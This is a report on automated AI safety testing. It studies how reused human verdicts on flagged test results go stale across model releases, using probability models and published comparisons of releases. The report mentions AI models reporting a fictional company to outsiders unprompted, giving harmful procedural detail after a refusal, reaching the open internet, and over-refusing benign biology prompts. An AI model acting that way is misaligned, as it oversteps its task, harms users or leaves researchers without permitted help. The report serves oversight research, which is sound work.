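# How long human verdicts stay accurate when automated safety tests are rerun on new AI models

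## What a frozen verdict is and how it can become wrong

Developers of large language models release new versions several times a year and run automated safety tests before each release. Each test sends the model a large set of inputs, including requests for harmful help and simulated jobs in which the model could misbehave. A program scores the responses, and people read the ones it flags. Developers reuse many of the inputs unchanged for the next version, and the program raises many of the same warnings again.

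A frozen verdict is a reviewer's decision on a warning, stored and applied to later model versions without a new review. Reusing verdicts can save work, but a verdict that is no longer true can hide a real failure. No published study appears to have measured directly how often that happens. The nearest evidence comes from probability theory, comparisons of model releases on the same prompts, studies of scoring programs that change, re-reviews of old labels, and the few evaluation pipelines that reuse verdicts.

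### One cycle of a recurring test

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source testing tool released in October 2025, carries out most of the cycle. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to try. An AI agent called the auditor then converses with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools in that situation. A judge model scores the transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and people read the most worrying transcripts. The pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, but only the seed instruction stays the same from one model to the next, because the auditor improvises.

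Some of the Petri scenarios were deliberately harmless, such as one in which a fictional company put sugar in candy, but models sometimes still tried to report the company to outsiders. Suppose a similar probe, which is a fixed test input that every version of a model receives, makes the model an office assistant with an email account at a candy factory. The model must summarise a folder of documents for tomorrow's meeting, and one document reveals in an alarmed tone that the candy contains sugar. Version 1 writes the summary and also emails the manager who set the task, suggesting that someone check the labels.

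A grader then scores the response automatically. The grader is a program, usually a language model, and some papers call it a "judge". It checks for unrequested disclosures and flags the email. A reviewer opens the transcript, sees that the email went only to the person who had asked for the work, and records a false alarm. This is a triage verdict, a human decision on a flagged result. The reviewer could also have chosen "real failure" or "acceptable". The team stores the verdict. When version 2 arrives, the team gives it the same folder, the grader raises the same flag, and the stored verdict is applied to close the case before anyone reads what version 2 wrote.

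A flag, which only marks a case for human review, is easily confused with the verdict the reviewer reaches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a model judges each transcript three times, and the software flags a case if, for instance, the votes split or the mean confidence behind the winning vote falls below 0.8. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in everyday services such as delivery, two master's students checked every automated judgment against the rubric and the full log, and the overall correction rate was below 5%. The students saw each automated judgment before confirming or correcting it, which may have kept the rate down. The rate also covers all judgments, flagged or not, so the share of false alarms among the flags could be much higher.

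### Why teams freeze verdicts

Human reviewers are scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened. This was a forensic search, not a routine test, but it gives an idea of how many more transcripts automated systems can flag than people can read.

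The same flags also recur across releases. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, describes grading that is deliberately conservative to reveal a wider variety of possible failures. On prompts about illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them anyway for the procedural detail. Anthropic had seen this pattern in past releases. A team that has already judged such a pattern several times has an obvious reason to reuse its last verdict. Reading new transcripts takes more work, but Anthropic's policy experts did read transcripts from each domain of that evaluation.

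Frozen verdicts also remove one source of noise from trends, which is disagreement between reviewers. If one reviewer calls the candy email a false alarm in March and another calls it a failure in September, the failure count rises although the model did nothing new. Developers already have trouble keeping the basis of comparison constant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in older cards. OpenAI has also moved to harder tests because of saturation, which occurs when models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. However, freezing verdicts also removes the rereading that would have caught a real change.

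### What the verdict attaches to

"False alarm" is an incomplete record until the team notes what it applies to. There are four candidates, running from narrow to broad:

- One saved response. The reviewer judged this particular email from version 1.
- The probe paired with one model version. The verdict covers whatever version 1 does with the candy folder, including on runs that nobody read.
- The probe itself. The verdict covers the candy folder whichever model receives it.
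- A recurring type of flag. The verdict covers every agent that writes to its own manager, even on probes that no reviewer has opened.

A new model release can't make a verdict on a saved response wrong, because the saved response stays the same. A verdict on a probe can become wrong because each release produces a new response, and the old verdict is applied to it. A verdict on a type of flag can become wrong in the same way, and it is based on even less reading per case.

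Whether it is safe to pair the probe with a version depends on what counts as a version. *Version Drift*, an essay on AI evaluation, points out that some model names are moving aliases, which a provider redirects to newer releases, and that the system prompt, tools or document index around a model can change while its name stays the same. Such changes can have a large effect. The same underlying model, Fable 5.1, gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single prompts through Anthropic's programming interface without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Even with every setting fixed, a model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so a verdict based on one response is only a guess about the others.

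Ordinary software tools face a similar choice. According to a 2022 reply in a GitHub discussion thread, GitHub's code scanner computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the line of code behind an alert and treats a later alert with the same fingerprint as the same alert. A user had complained that alerts marked "won't fix" came back after automatic version updates, and the reply suggested that edits to those lines might be the cause. Dependency-Track, a tool that tracks known vulnerabilities in a program's components, has the opposite problem because it keeps a finding suppressed until a user removes the suppression. The choice is harder for language models because a model seldom writes the same email twice. Fingerprinting the response would therefore reopen nearly every case, and fingerprinting the probe would reopen none.

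*Scanning the Harness* (2026) is a study of risky settings in code repositories that work with AI coding agents. Its script checks each flagged repository at a pinned commit, a fixed snapshot of the code, so later updates to the repository cannot undermine an old verdict. The study matches human verdicts to findings by repository and rule. The saved records also include the name of the model that adjudicated disputed cases, because the current script calls a different one by default. Researchers cannot pin what they are judging in this way when the purpose of the test is to examine a new model.

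### Four causes of a wrong verdict

A frozen verdict is stale if a competent reviewer would not give the same verdict on the current model's response under the current standard. The stale rate is the share of frozen verdicts that are stale at a given release. If each release makes some share of the remaining accurate verdicts stale, the stale rate rises over successive releases.

Suppose that version 2, given the candy folder, writes to a newspaper instead of the manager. The grader raises the same flag as before, and the stored "false alarm" verdict closes the case even though the model's behaviour has changed. The model need not change dramatically for this to happen. In the Petri tests, Anthropic found that whistleblowing depended heavily on how much autonomy the system prompt gave the model and on whether the fictional company's leaders were complicit.

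Now suppose that version 2 sends the same email to the same manager, but the team has since decided that agents should not volunteer accusations to anyone. The email is now a real failure because the standard changed. Such a change can make even verdicts on saved responses wrong. Anthropic tightened a standard when it introduced new multi-turn tests for influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway opinion, with Fable 5.1. Under the updated criteria, partial assistance toward a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the response doesn't complete the request. A stored verdict of "acceptable" would be wrong under these criteria if it was given only because the response was incomplete.

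The grader can change while the model and the standard stay the same. Suppose the candy summary has always included an employee's private phone number, copied from the folder, and the old grader ignored it. A new grader raises the "unrequested disclosure" flag for the phone number. The reviewer's verdict was about the email, but it is now applied to a flag about personal data. (If the reviewer had meant to clear the whole response, missing the phone number would have been an oversight, so the record needs to include the reason for the flag.) A changed detector slightly altered a published capability score in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result on HLE, a test of difficult expert questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved cheating detector flagged three more cases. The model had not changed. A team can watch for such shifts by having the grader periodically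 rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed set of responses with fixed human labels.

A verdict can also be wrong from the start. For example, version 1 might have copied the food regulator into an email, and the reviewer might have missed the extra address. That verdict would be wrong for every later release, but it would not strictly be stale, because a verdict goes stale only when a change in the model's behaviour, the standard or the grader makes it wrong.

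A second reviewer who reads version 5's response and disagrees with the stored verdict cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of these causes is responsible. Saved responses help distinguish them. If a careful reviewer rereads version 1's response under the old standard and still disagrees, the original verdict was probably a mistake. If the reviewer disagrees only under the new standard, the standard changed. If version 1's response still earns the old verdict today but version 5's does not, the model's behavior changed. Running the old grader on version 5's response shows whether the meaning of a flag has changed.

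Without such checks, a study could badly overstate staleness, especially in close cases. *Scanning the Harness* reports that one author's manual verdicts agreed with the pipeline's labels on 93.3% of 743 matched pairs. On the 157 pairs that had needed a model to adjudicate, agreement fell to 70.7%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.23 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). These disagreements were between a person and a program judging the same findings, so they did not come from a change in model version.

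### When the old answer was too poor to matter

A harder case arises when the reviewer dismissed a response because nobody could have used it. For example, a probe might ask for a program to get round the two-ticket limit at a village fair. Version 1 complies, but its program does not run, and the reviewer records "acceptable". Version 4 also complies, and its program works. The behaviour has changed because the model can now write a working program, but the count of refusals is the same for both versions, and a grader that looks for compliance flags both responses.

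It is reasonable to judge a response by how much it would help someone do harm. OpenAI scores responses in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, which try to get a model past its refusals, by whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. In some child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 accepted an academic or protective framing and gave operational detail. Anthropic reasoned similarly that these answers would not meaningfully help someone who meant harm, because protective literature already contains information at that level. That judgment holds for the level of detail in the responses Anthropic reviewed. If it were attached to the probe, it would also cover a later model that gave more detail.

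Verdicts of "harmless because useless" probably become wrong sooner than most, since developers work to make each release more capable. If reviewers record their reasons alongside their verdicts, a team can at least find this group and reread it when a stronger version arrives.

### Flips, churn and label drift

Much of the related evidence comes from research on model updates. A regression test is one that engineers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. OpenAI uses regression testing to check new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a frozen suite of core cases and past failures, to be rerun after any change to a product's model, prompt templates or main underlying documents. Testers compare the new results with the old baseline to find broken constraints,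 such as a weakened refusal, and do not require identical text.

A flip is a change of outcome on the same probe between two versions or two runs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applies the measure to language models with a fixed regression set, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that it is used for language-model version updates.

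The churn rate is the share of test items whose outcome changed in either direction. On a pass-or-fail test, it equals positive flips plus negative flips, while the change in the overall score equals positive flips minus negative flips. Many outcomes can therefore change even when the score barely does. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an old classifier with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. If the new classifier keeps every correct answer of the old one, churn is 1%. If it corrects all of the old errors but makes its own errors on other items, churn is 10% plus 9%, or 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Accuracy alone is not enough to work out how far below that limit the churn is.

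The same arithmetic applies to safety scores. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of Anthropic's harmful single prompts, compared with 94.67% for Fable 5.1. If each prompt had one outcome per model, between 1.67% and 8.99% of the prompts changed outcome. Opus 5 failed 3.66% of the prompts, and a reviewer could see anywhere from none to all of them flagged again for Fable 5.1.

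Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, counted flips by comparing five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 in pairs as they labelled comments and discussions toxic or non-toxic. They found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from correct to wrong, and in 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction failed. The 10.9% is a poor guide to current safety tests because the models are long obsolete and the study measured correct labelling, not safe conduct. The more durable finding is that overall accuracy can rise even when some previously correct predictions become wrong.

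A flip is also different from a stale verdict. If the candy flag disappears with version 3, the outcome has flipped, but nobody consults the stored verdict. When the ticket program starts to work, the flag remains but its verdict is stale. Calculating the stale rate from churn also requires knowing how many of the returning flags a reviewer would now judge differently.

"Label drift", a change over time in a dataset's labels, can mean two things. The mix of labels can change while every old label still fits its old response. For example, 30 of 100 flags might be real failures in spring and 10 in autumn, perhaps because the model improved. The right label for the same item can also change, as when a new policy on accusations turns the candy email from a false alarm into a failure. Zhou similarly distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs that a system receives, from concept drift, a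 change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs. Fixed probes prevent data drift in the prompts but not in the responses that reviewers read, because every model version writes new ones.

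## Calculating how fast reused verdicts become wrong

Probability theory can show how a given amount of change at each release builds up in a file of old verdicts, but it cannot supply a stale rate. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every probe has a stored verdict, either safe (covering both "false alarm" and "acceptable") or unsafe ("real failure"). It also assumes that the original reviewers were right and that neither the standard nor the grader has changed since. Finally, it assumes that each model version has one true outcome per probe, the verdict that a competent reviewer would give its response, although real models often vary from run to run.

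The stale rate at a given release is then:

stale rate = (probes whose true outcome differs from the stored one) ÷ (all probes)

The stale rate counts both probes recorded as safe that have become unsafe and probes recorded as unsafe that no longer fail. Like churn, it adds the two groups together, while the overall score changes only by the difference between them.

### A steady score can hide stale verdicts

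A hypothetical test has 1,000 probes, with 950 recorded as safe and 50 as unsafe. At the next release, 2% of the safe ones become unsafe, adding 19 failures, and the developer fixes 40% of the unsafe ones, removing 20.

| | Now safe | Now unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On file as safe | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| On file as unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

The number of failures falls from 50 to 49, so a chart of the score would look flat. Yet 39 verdicts (3.9%) are stale. A team that relied on the old verdicts would look for 20 failures that no longer happen and miss 19 of the 49 current ones (39%), which are recorded as safe.

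The score alone only loosely limits how many verdicts could be stale. If the number of failures falls from 50 to 49, anywhere from 1 to 99 verdicts could be stale.

Real models show this kind of cancellation, at least when researchers count correct answers. *Positive-Congruent Training*, the image-recognition work that defined negative flips, describes two networks that differed only in their random starting point. Both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, was the same to one decimal place with and without these words. Its chance of answering an individual question correctly moved by an average of 4.3 percentage points, after subtracting an estimate of sampling noise. For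 the newer GPT-5.5, average accuracy changed by 0.3 points and the chance of answering an individual question correctly moved by an average of 2.4 points. Neither study tested safety, and the second compared each model only with itself, so it does not measure what changes when a new model is released.

Published flip rates also use different denominators, so a team that borrows one can misread it. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, not by all the test items. In the invented test, the denominator makes little difference for the new failures, which are 1.9% of all probes and 2% of the safe ones. But the 20 fixes are 2% of all probes and 40% of the unsafe ones. A team that took 2% as the error rate of the unsafe verdicts would trust them far too much.

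### Several releases

Teams may keep a verdict for more than one release, and the simplest way to track its accuracy is with a two-state Markov chain. Each probe is either safe or unsafe, and its chance of switching at the next release depends only on its current state. Let *a* be the chance that a safe probe turns unsafe (0.02 in the example) and *b* the chance that an unsafe one turns safe (0.40). Let *w*(*n*) be the chance that a probe on file as safe is actually unsafe after *n* releases. Then *w*(0) = 0, because the reviewers were right.

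A probe is unsafe after the next release if it was already unsafe and stayed that way, or if it was safe and turned:

*w*(*n* + 1) = (1 − *b*) × *w*(*n*) + *a* × (1 − *w*(*n*)) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *w*(*n*)

With the example's rates, *w*(1) is 0.02 and *w*(2) is 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.02, or 0.0316.

To get a formula for any number of releases, first find the level at which *w* would stop changing. Setting *w*(*n* + 1) equal to *w*(*n*) gives *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which is 0.048 here. Subtracting that level from both sides of the equation shows that the distance to it shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *a* − *b*, at every release. Since *w* starts at zero, the initial distance is the level itself, and so:

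*w*(*n*) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ]

The Cambridge course notes *IB Markov Chains* derive the same result from the eigenvalues of the table of switching chances. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the chance that a verdict of unsafe has become wrong. The averages for the 1,000 probes are as follows.

| Releases since review | Safe verdicts now wrong | Unsafe verdicts now wrong | Stale rate | Current failures | Share of current failures on file as safe |
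|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 40% | 3.9% | 49.0 | 39% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 63% | 6.2% | 48.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 77% | 7.5% | 48.1 | 76% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 89% | 8.7% | 47.8 | 88% |
| Long run | 4.8% | 95% | 9.3% | 47.6 | 95% |

The number of failures falls by fewer than three over the whole period, but the recorded verdicts gradually become useless for finding them. After one release, a probe recorded as unsafe has a 60% chance of failing, compared with 2% for a probe recorded as safe. After five releases, the chances are 11% and 4.4%. In the long run, both are 4.8%.

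The errors level off because some probes switch back. After two releases, almost 4% of the safe probes have failed at least once, but the developer has already fixed some of those failures, so the old verdicts on those probes are correct again by luck.

### What the two errors cost

When a safe verdict has become wrong, nobody opens the transcript, so the model may be released with a failure that the safety report leaves out. An unsafe verdict that has become wrong usually does less harm. Engineers look for a fault that no longer exists, or the team delays a release. The team might also train the model further against that fault and make it overcautious. In the example, the 20 outdated unsafe verdicts also make the wrong safe verdicts harder to notice, because they keep the recorded number of failures close to the true number.

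The errors do not offset each other. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately because a model that learns one fact has not recovered another it forgot. Similarly, fixing a failure on a question about drug doses does not make up for the model starting to help with phishing.

One way to weigh the two errors is a loss ratio, the harm from missing a danger divided by the harm from a false alarm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the case of a regulator who considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That ratio applies to decisions about whole models. If a team applied it to single verdicts, the 19 hidden failures in the example would count as 1,900 units of harm and the 20 outdated ones as 20.

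The ratio also affects which probes reviewers should reread first. Rereading all 50 unsafe probes would correct 20 verdicts, or one for every 2.5 readings. Rereading the 950 safe ones would correct 19, or one for every 50. A team that only wanted to correct as many verdicts as possible would therefore start with the unsafe probes, where each reading corrects 20 times as many verdicts on average. But if a hidden failure is more than 20 times as serious as an outdated one, rereading a safe probe is more valuable. At a ratio of 100, it is five times as valuable.

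### When the assumptions fail

The least plausible assumption is that developers fix hidden failures as often as known ones. The 40% rate describes failures recorded as unsafe, which engineers are presumably working on. A failure recorded as safe gets no such attention because the reused verdict hides it, so it may disappear only as a side effect of other training. If the rate for hidden failures were 10%, the share of wrong safe verdicts would still start at 2% but would rise toward 17% instead of 4.8%. If hidden failures never went away, the share would pass 18% after ten releases and keep rising.

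The rates can also change from one release to the next. Sheng and Lu tested updates of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their counts imply that one update broke at most 14% of the previously correct answers and another broke at least 23%. Each figure is based on fewer than 20 flips, so some of the difference could be chance. A small improvement in the score does not mean that few answers changed. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of how to make updates more compatible, found that updates broke more correct answers when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Both studies measured performance on ordinary tasks, so their rates should not be used for safety verdicts. The recurrence still works when the rates vary if the team enters new values of *a* and *b* for each release.

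Some probes are also much more likely to change than others. Suppose that 95 of the 950 safe probes are borderline, each with a 20% chance of turning unsafe at every release, and the other 855 never change. The first release still produces 19 new failures. With a 40% chance of repair at each release, however, the share of wrong safe verdicts levels off at 3.3%, rather than the 4.8% expected if every probe had the same 2% chance of turning unsafe, because the same few probes keep switching back and forth. Statisticians call this a mover-stayer model. Using a single average rate here overstates the long-run share of wrong verdicts and doesn't show that rereading only the 95 borderline probes would find every hidden failure.

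Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in their experiment with meaningless words. The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The affected questions differed from model to model. On two of the benchmarks, they found no noticeable positive correlation between any pair of models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A list of fragile probes made for one version may therefore be of little use in predicting which probes will be fragile for the next.

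It would be risky to leave responses out of a re-review because the old model was confident in them. Sheng and Lu found that negative flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers, but the link was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for code. Most safety probes ask for free text or a series of actions, which resemble code more than multiple choice.

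When probes tend to turn unsafe together, the number of new failures varies more between releases, but its average stays the same. If 950 probes each have a 2% chance of turning unsafe, the expected number of new failures is 19. If the probes are independent, the actual number will fall between about 11 and 27 in most releases. But test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a change in the model tends to affect the variants alike. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, is to multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of probes in each family of variants and *r* is the correlation within a family. Families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which widens the usual range to roughly 3 to 35 new failures.

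The calculation fails altogether when a single large policy change makes many verdicts wrong at once. Suppose 100 of the 950 safe verdicts cover cases like the candy email, and the team then bans unprompted accusations. All 100 become wrong on the same day. If 2% of the other 850 also become wrong at the next release, the total is 117, or 12.3%, which is more than twice the long-run level in the table. If each probe independently had a 2% chance of changing, 117 would be more than 20 standard deviations above the average. Retraining that changed the AI model's behaviour across a whole category would have the same effect.

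An average over past releases does not predict a sudden change like this. If no safe probes change in nine releases and 20% change in the tenth, the average is 2% per release, but 20% of the safe verdicts are wrong after the tenth. When a policy changes, it makes sense to review every verdict in the affected category again and keep the formula for ordinary releases.

### How many verdicts to reread

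A team can measure its own stale rate by drawing stored verdicts at random and having a reviewer judge the current model's responses. The reviewer should not see the stored verdict, which could sway the new one.

Suppose the reviewer rereads 100 randomly chosen verdicts and finds none stale. If the true stale rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the stale rate is below about 3%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of verdicts checked. The same calculation gives the sample size needed for other limits.

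| Upper limit on the stale rate (95% confidence) | Verdicts to reread, if none is stale |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sample sizes are slightly larger than necessary for a small file, because rereading 299 of 950 verdicts leaves only 651 unread. Finding one stale verdict among 100 reread, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the stale share from 3% to about 4.7%.

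A sample can be clean even when some of the other verdicts are wrong. In the invented test, 2% of the safe verdicts are wrong after one release, and a sample of 100 would include none of the 19 hidden failures about one time in eight. The 3% upper limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every stale verdict in the sample. If the reviewer overlooked half of them, the limit would be about 6%.

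Small samples are even worse for tracking changes over time. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 clean results are enough to conclude that a single model's rate is below 1%. The same statistics apply to stale rates, so a team that rereads 100 verdicts per release can rule out a very high stale rate but could easily miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

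The limit holds even when probes are related, as long as the team draws individual verdicts at random from the whole file, because it then doesn't depend on how the file is arranged. If the team instead picks ten families and reads ten probes from each, a correlation of 0.1 within each family gives a design effect of 1.9, so the 100 readings carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the exact formula gives only an approximation.

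The team should sample safe and unsafe verdicts separately. A random 100 from the invented file would contain only about five unsafe verdicts, and even if all five were still correct, the upper limit on that group's stale rate would be 45%. A combined stale rate would also be hard to interpret. A rate of 3% across 1,000 probes means 30 wrong verdicts. These could all be unsafe verdicts, in which case 60% of that group would be out of date but the model would have no hidden failures. They could also all be safe verdicts, and then the model would have 30 failures recorded as safe.

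With only 50 unsafe verdicts, the simplest plan is to reread all of them and a random sample of the 950 safe ones. Rereading every unsafe verdict leaves no sampling error in that group. A sample of 299 safe verdicts would bring the total to 349 readings and, if none of the 299 was stale, would put the upper limit on the share of hidden failures below 1%. At the first release after a full review, the two groups also give separate estimates of *b* and *a*, which the team needs to project the stale rate forward. The upper limit applies only to the release that the reviewer read, because the next one could bring a policy change or a much higher rate of new failures.

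## Safety prompts rerun on successive releases

The calculation needs real rates of change. The closest available data come from studies that gave the same safety prompts to successive versions of a model. These studies measured refusals, harmful answers as judged by other models, or human ratings of harm. None compared new triage verdicts with stored ones, so their figures are only indirect evidence about the stale rate.

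*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift as the probability that the next version of a model gives a request a different type of outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal. This is the churn rate applied to types of outcome. A change may be an improvement, but someone should still inspect the request. Drift does not include changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same, so it would not show that the village-fair ticket program had started to work.

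### Three versions of Claude Opus

The most detailed comparison of single prompts concerns refusals in biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts by giving each of 47 protein-design tasks three different target proteins. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a protein from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, with the same short system prompt.

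Three language models from other developers graded each response on a five-step scale that runs from full compliance to direct refusal and empty answers, and the majority label counted. A human expert reviewed only a sample of the responses that received three different labels. Grader error probably matters less here than in most safety tests, because a refusal is easy to recognise. Across the main set of models, the graders gave three different labels to 2% of responses, and in all but one of those 257 cases they differed over the kind of refusal.

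| Share of responses that were refusals | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, no prompt changed its majority outcome over the five trials. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 23 of the 141 prompts (16%) changed from an answer to a refusal, and 21 of those 23 were benign. The average is about 8% per release, but neither update had a rate close to that.

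Since the versions received the same prompts, their results form pairs, and Weidener and colleagues compared them with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The test ignores every pair in which both versions refused or both answered. Let *x* be the number of pairs in which only the newer version refused, and *y* the number in which only the older one did. If the update made refusals neither more nor less common, a pair that differs is equally likely to fall into either group, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

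(|*x* − *y*| − 1)² ÷ (*x* + *y*)

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

There were 703 matched pairs of single trials. From 4.5 to 4.6, three pairs changed towards refusal and three away from it, so the statistic is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17, which is no evidence of a shift. From 4.6 to 4.7, 112 pairs changed towards refusal and one away from it, so the statistic is 110² ÷ 113, or 107. This second figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because five trials of the same prompt tend to agree and so are not independent. But counting each prompt only once still leaves 23 changes towards refusal and none away from it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about once in four million tries.

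McNemar's test detects whether verdicts shifted more in one direction than the other, but a team with stored verdicts also needs to know how many changed. In the invented test of 1,000 probes, 19 became unsafe and 20 became safe, so 39 verdicts were stale even though the test statistic was exactly zero. A team should therefore look at both counts. They are reassuring for the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, where only 6 of 703 pairs changed.

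### What the refusals would have done to stored verdicts

If a reviewer had given a verdict on every prompt for Opus 4.6, counting the refusal of a benign request as a failure, 21 of the 141 verdicts (15%) would have been stale for Opus 4.7. The verdicts on the two borderline prompts would depend on whether the reviewer thought the model should answer them.

That overall figure again combines two very different groups. Opus 4.6 answered in about 176 of the matched trials, and Opus 4.7 refused in 112 of those, or 64%. Opus 4.6 refused in roughly 527 trials, and Opus 4.7 answered in only one of them. A stored note that Opus 4.6 handled a request properly would therefore have been a poor guide to how Opus 4.7 responded, while a note that it refused would almost always have remained accurate.

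A team that looks only for dangerous answers would not have consulted the old verdict, because a refusal is not flagged as harmful content. All three versions also refused every trial of 15 further prompts that any well-behaved model ought to refuse. The study shows that one release can change the outcome of about a sixth of a fixed set of safety prompts, but here the change made the model more cautious and less useful to legitimate researchers.

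The 21 benign changes were concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. Eight of the nine benign prompts about designing a protein that binds to a target changed, as did five of the six about designing entirely new proteins. Rereading one randomly chosen response to the binding prompts would have had an eight-in-nine chance of exposing a change. When prompts fall into families like these, a reviewer can learn a lot from a few readings per family, if someone has already grouped the prompts sensibly.

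The model itself may not have changed. Across all four Anthropic models in the study, 99.8% of refusals had a safety policy as the recorded reason. In a follow-up with different system prompts, most of the Anthropic refusals were blocked responses from the company's API. Weidener and colleagues conclude that their results describe the whole route by which a user reaches the model, including any filter around it. If Anthropic changed the filter, a verdict on "Opus 4.6" could become inaccurate between releases. The study also tested all three versions in May 2026, when they may have behaved differently than they did at launch.

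### Human ratings across eight releases

Having people judge the responses themselves is closer to triage. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful output). Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. The researchers sent them to four models and later to their successors. Annotators who did not know which model they were reading rated every response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) and marked plain refusals. Seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve the second, for a total of 82,256 ratings.

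The attack success rate in the table is roughly the share of ratings that indicated any harm. The last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out "mildly harmful" ratings.

| Older → newer model | Plain refusals | Attack success rate | Rated moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
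| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

Refusals almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but 73% of GPT-5's ratings were for answers that engaged with the prompt and did no harm. Even if every harmful rating had been for a prompt that GPT-4o refused, more than half of the prompts GPT-4o refused would have received harmless answers from GPT-5. The verdict "safe" would still be correct for those prompts, though no longer because the model refused. Counting every change from refusal to answer as a stale verdict would mark nearly all of the "safe, refused" verdicts on GPT-4o as stale, so this method can greatly overstate the stale rate.

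Whether GPT-5 did better or worse than GPT-4o depends on how much harm a reviewer tolerates. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4% to 14%, which raised the attack success rate, while ratings of "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. A triage verdict requires a cut-off on this scale, so a team that dismissed mild harm would have recorded an improvement and a stricter team a decline.

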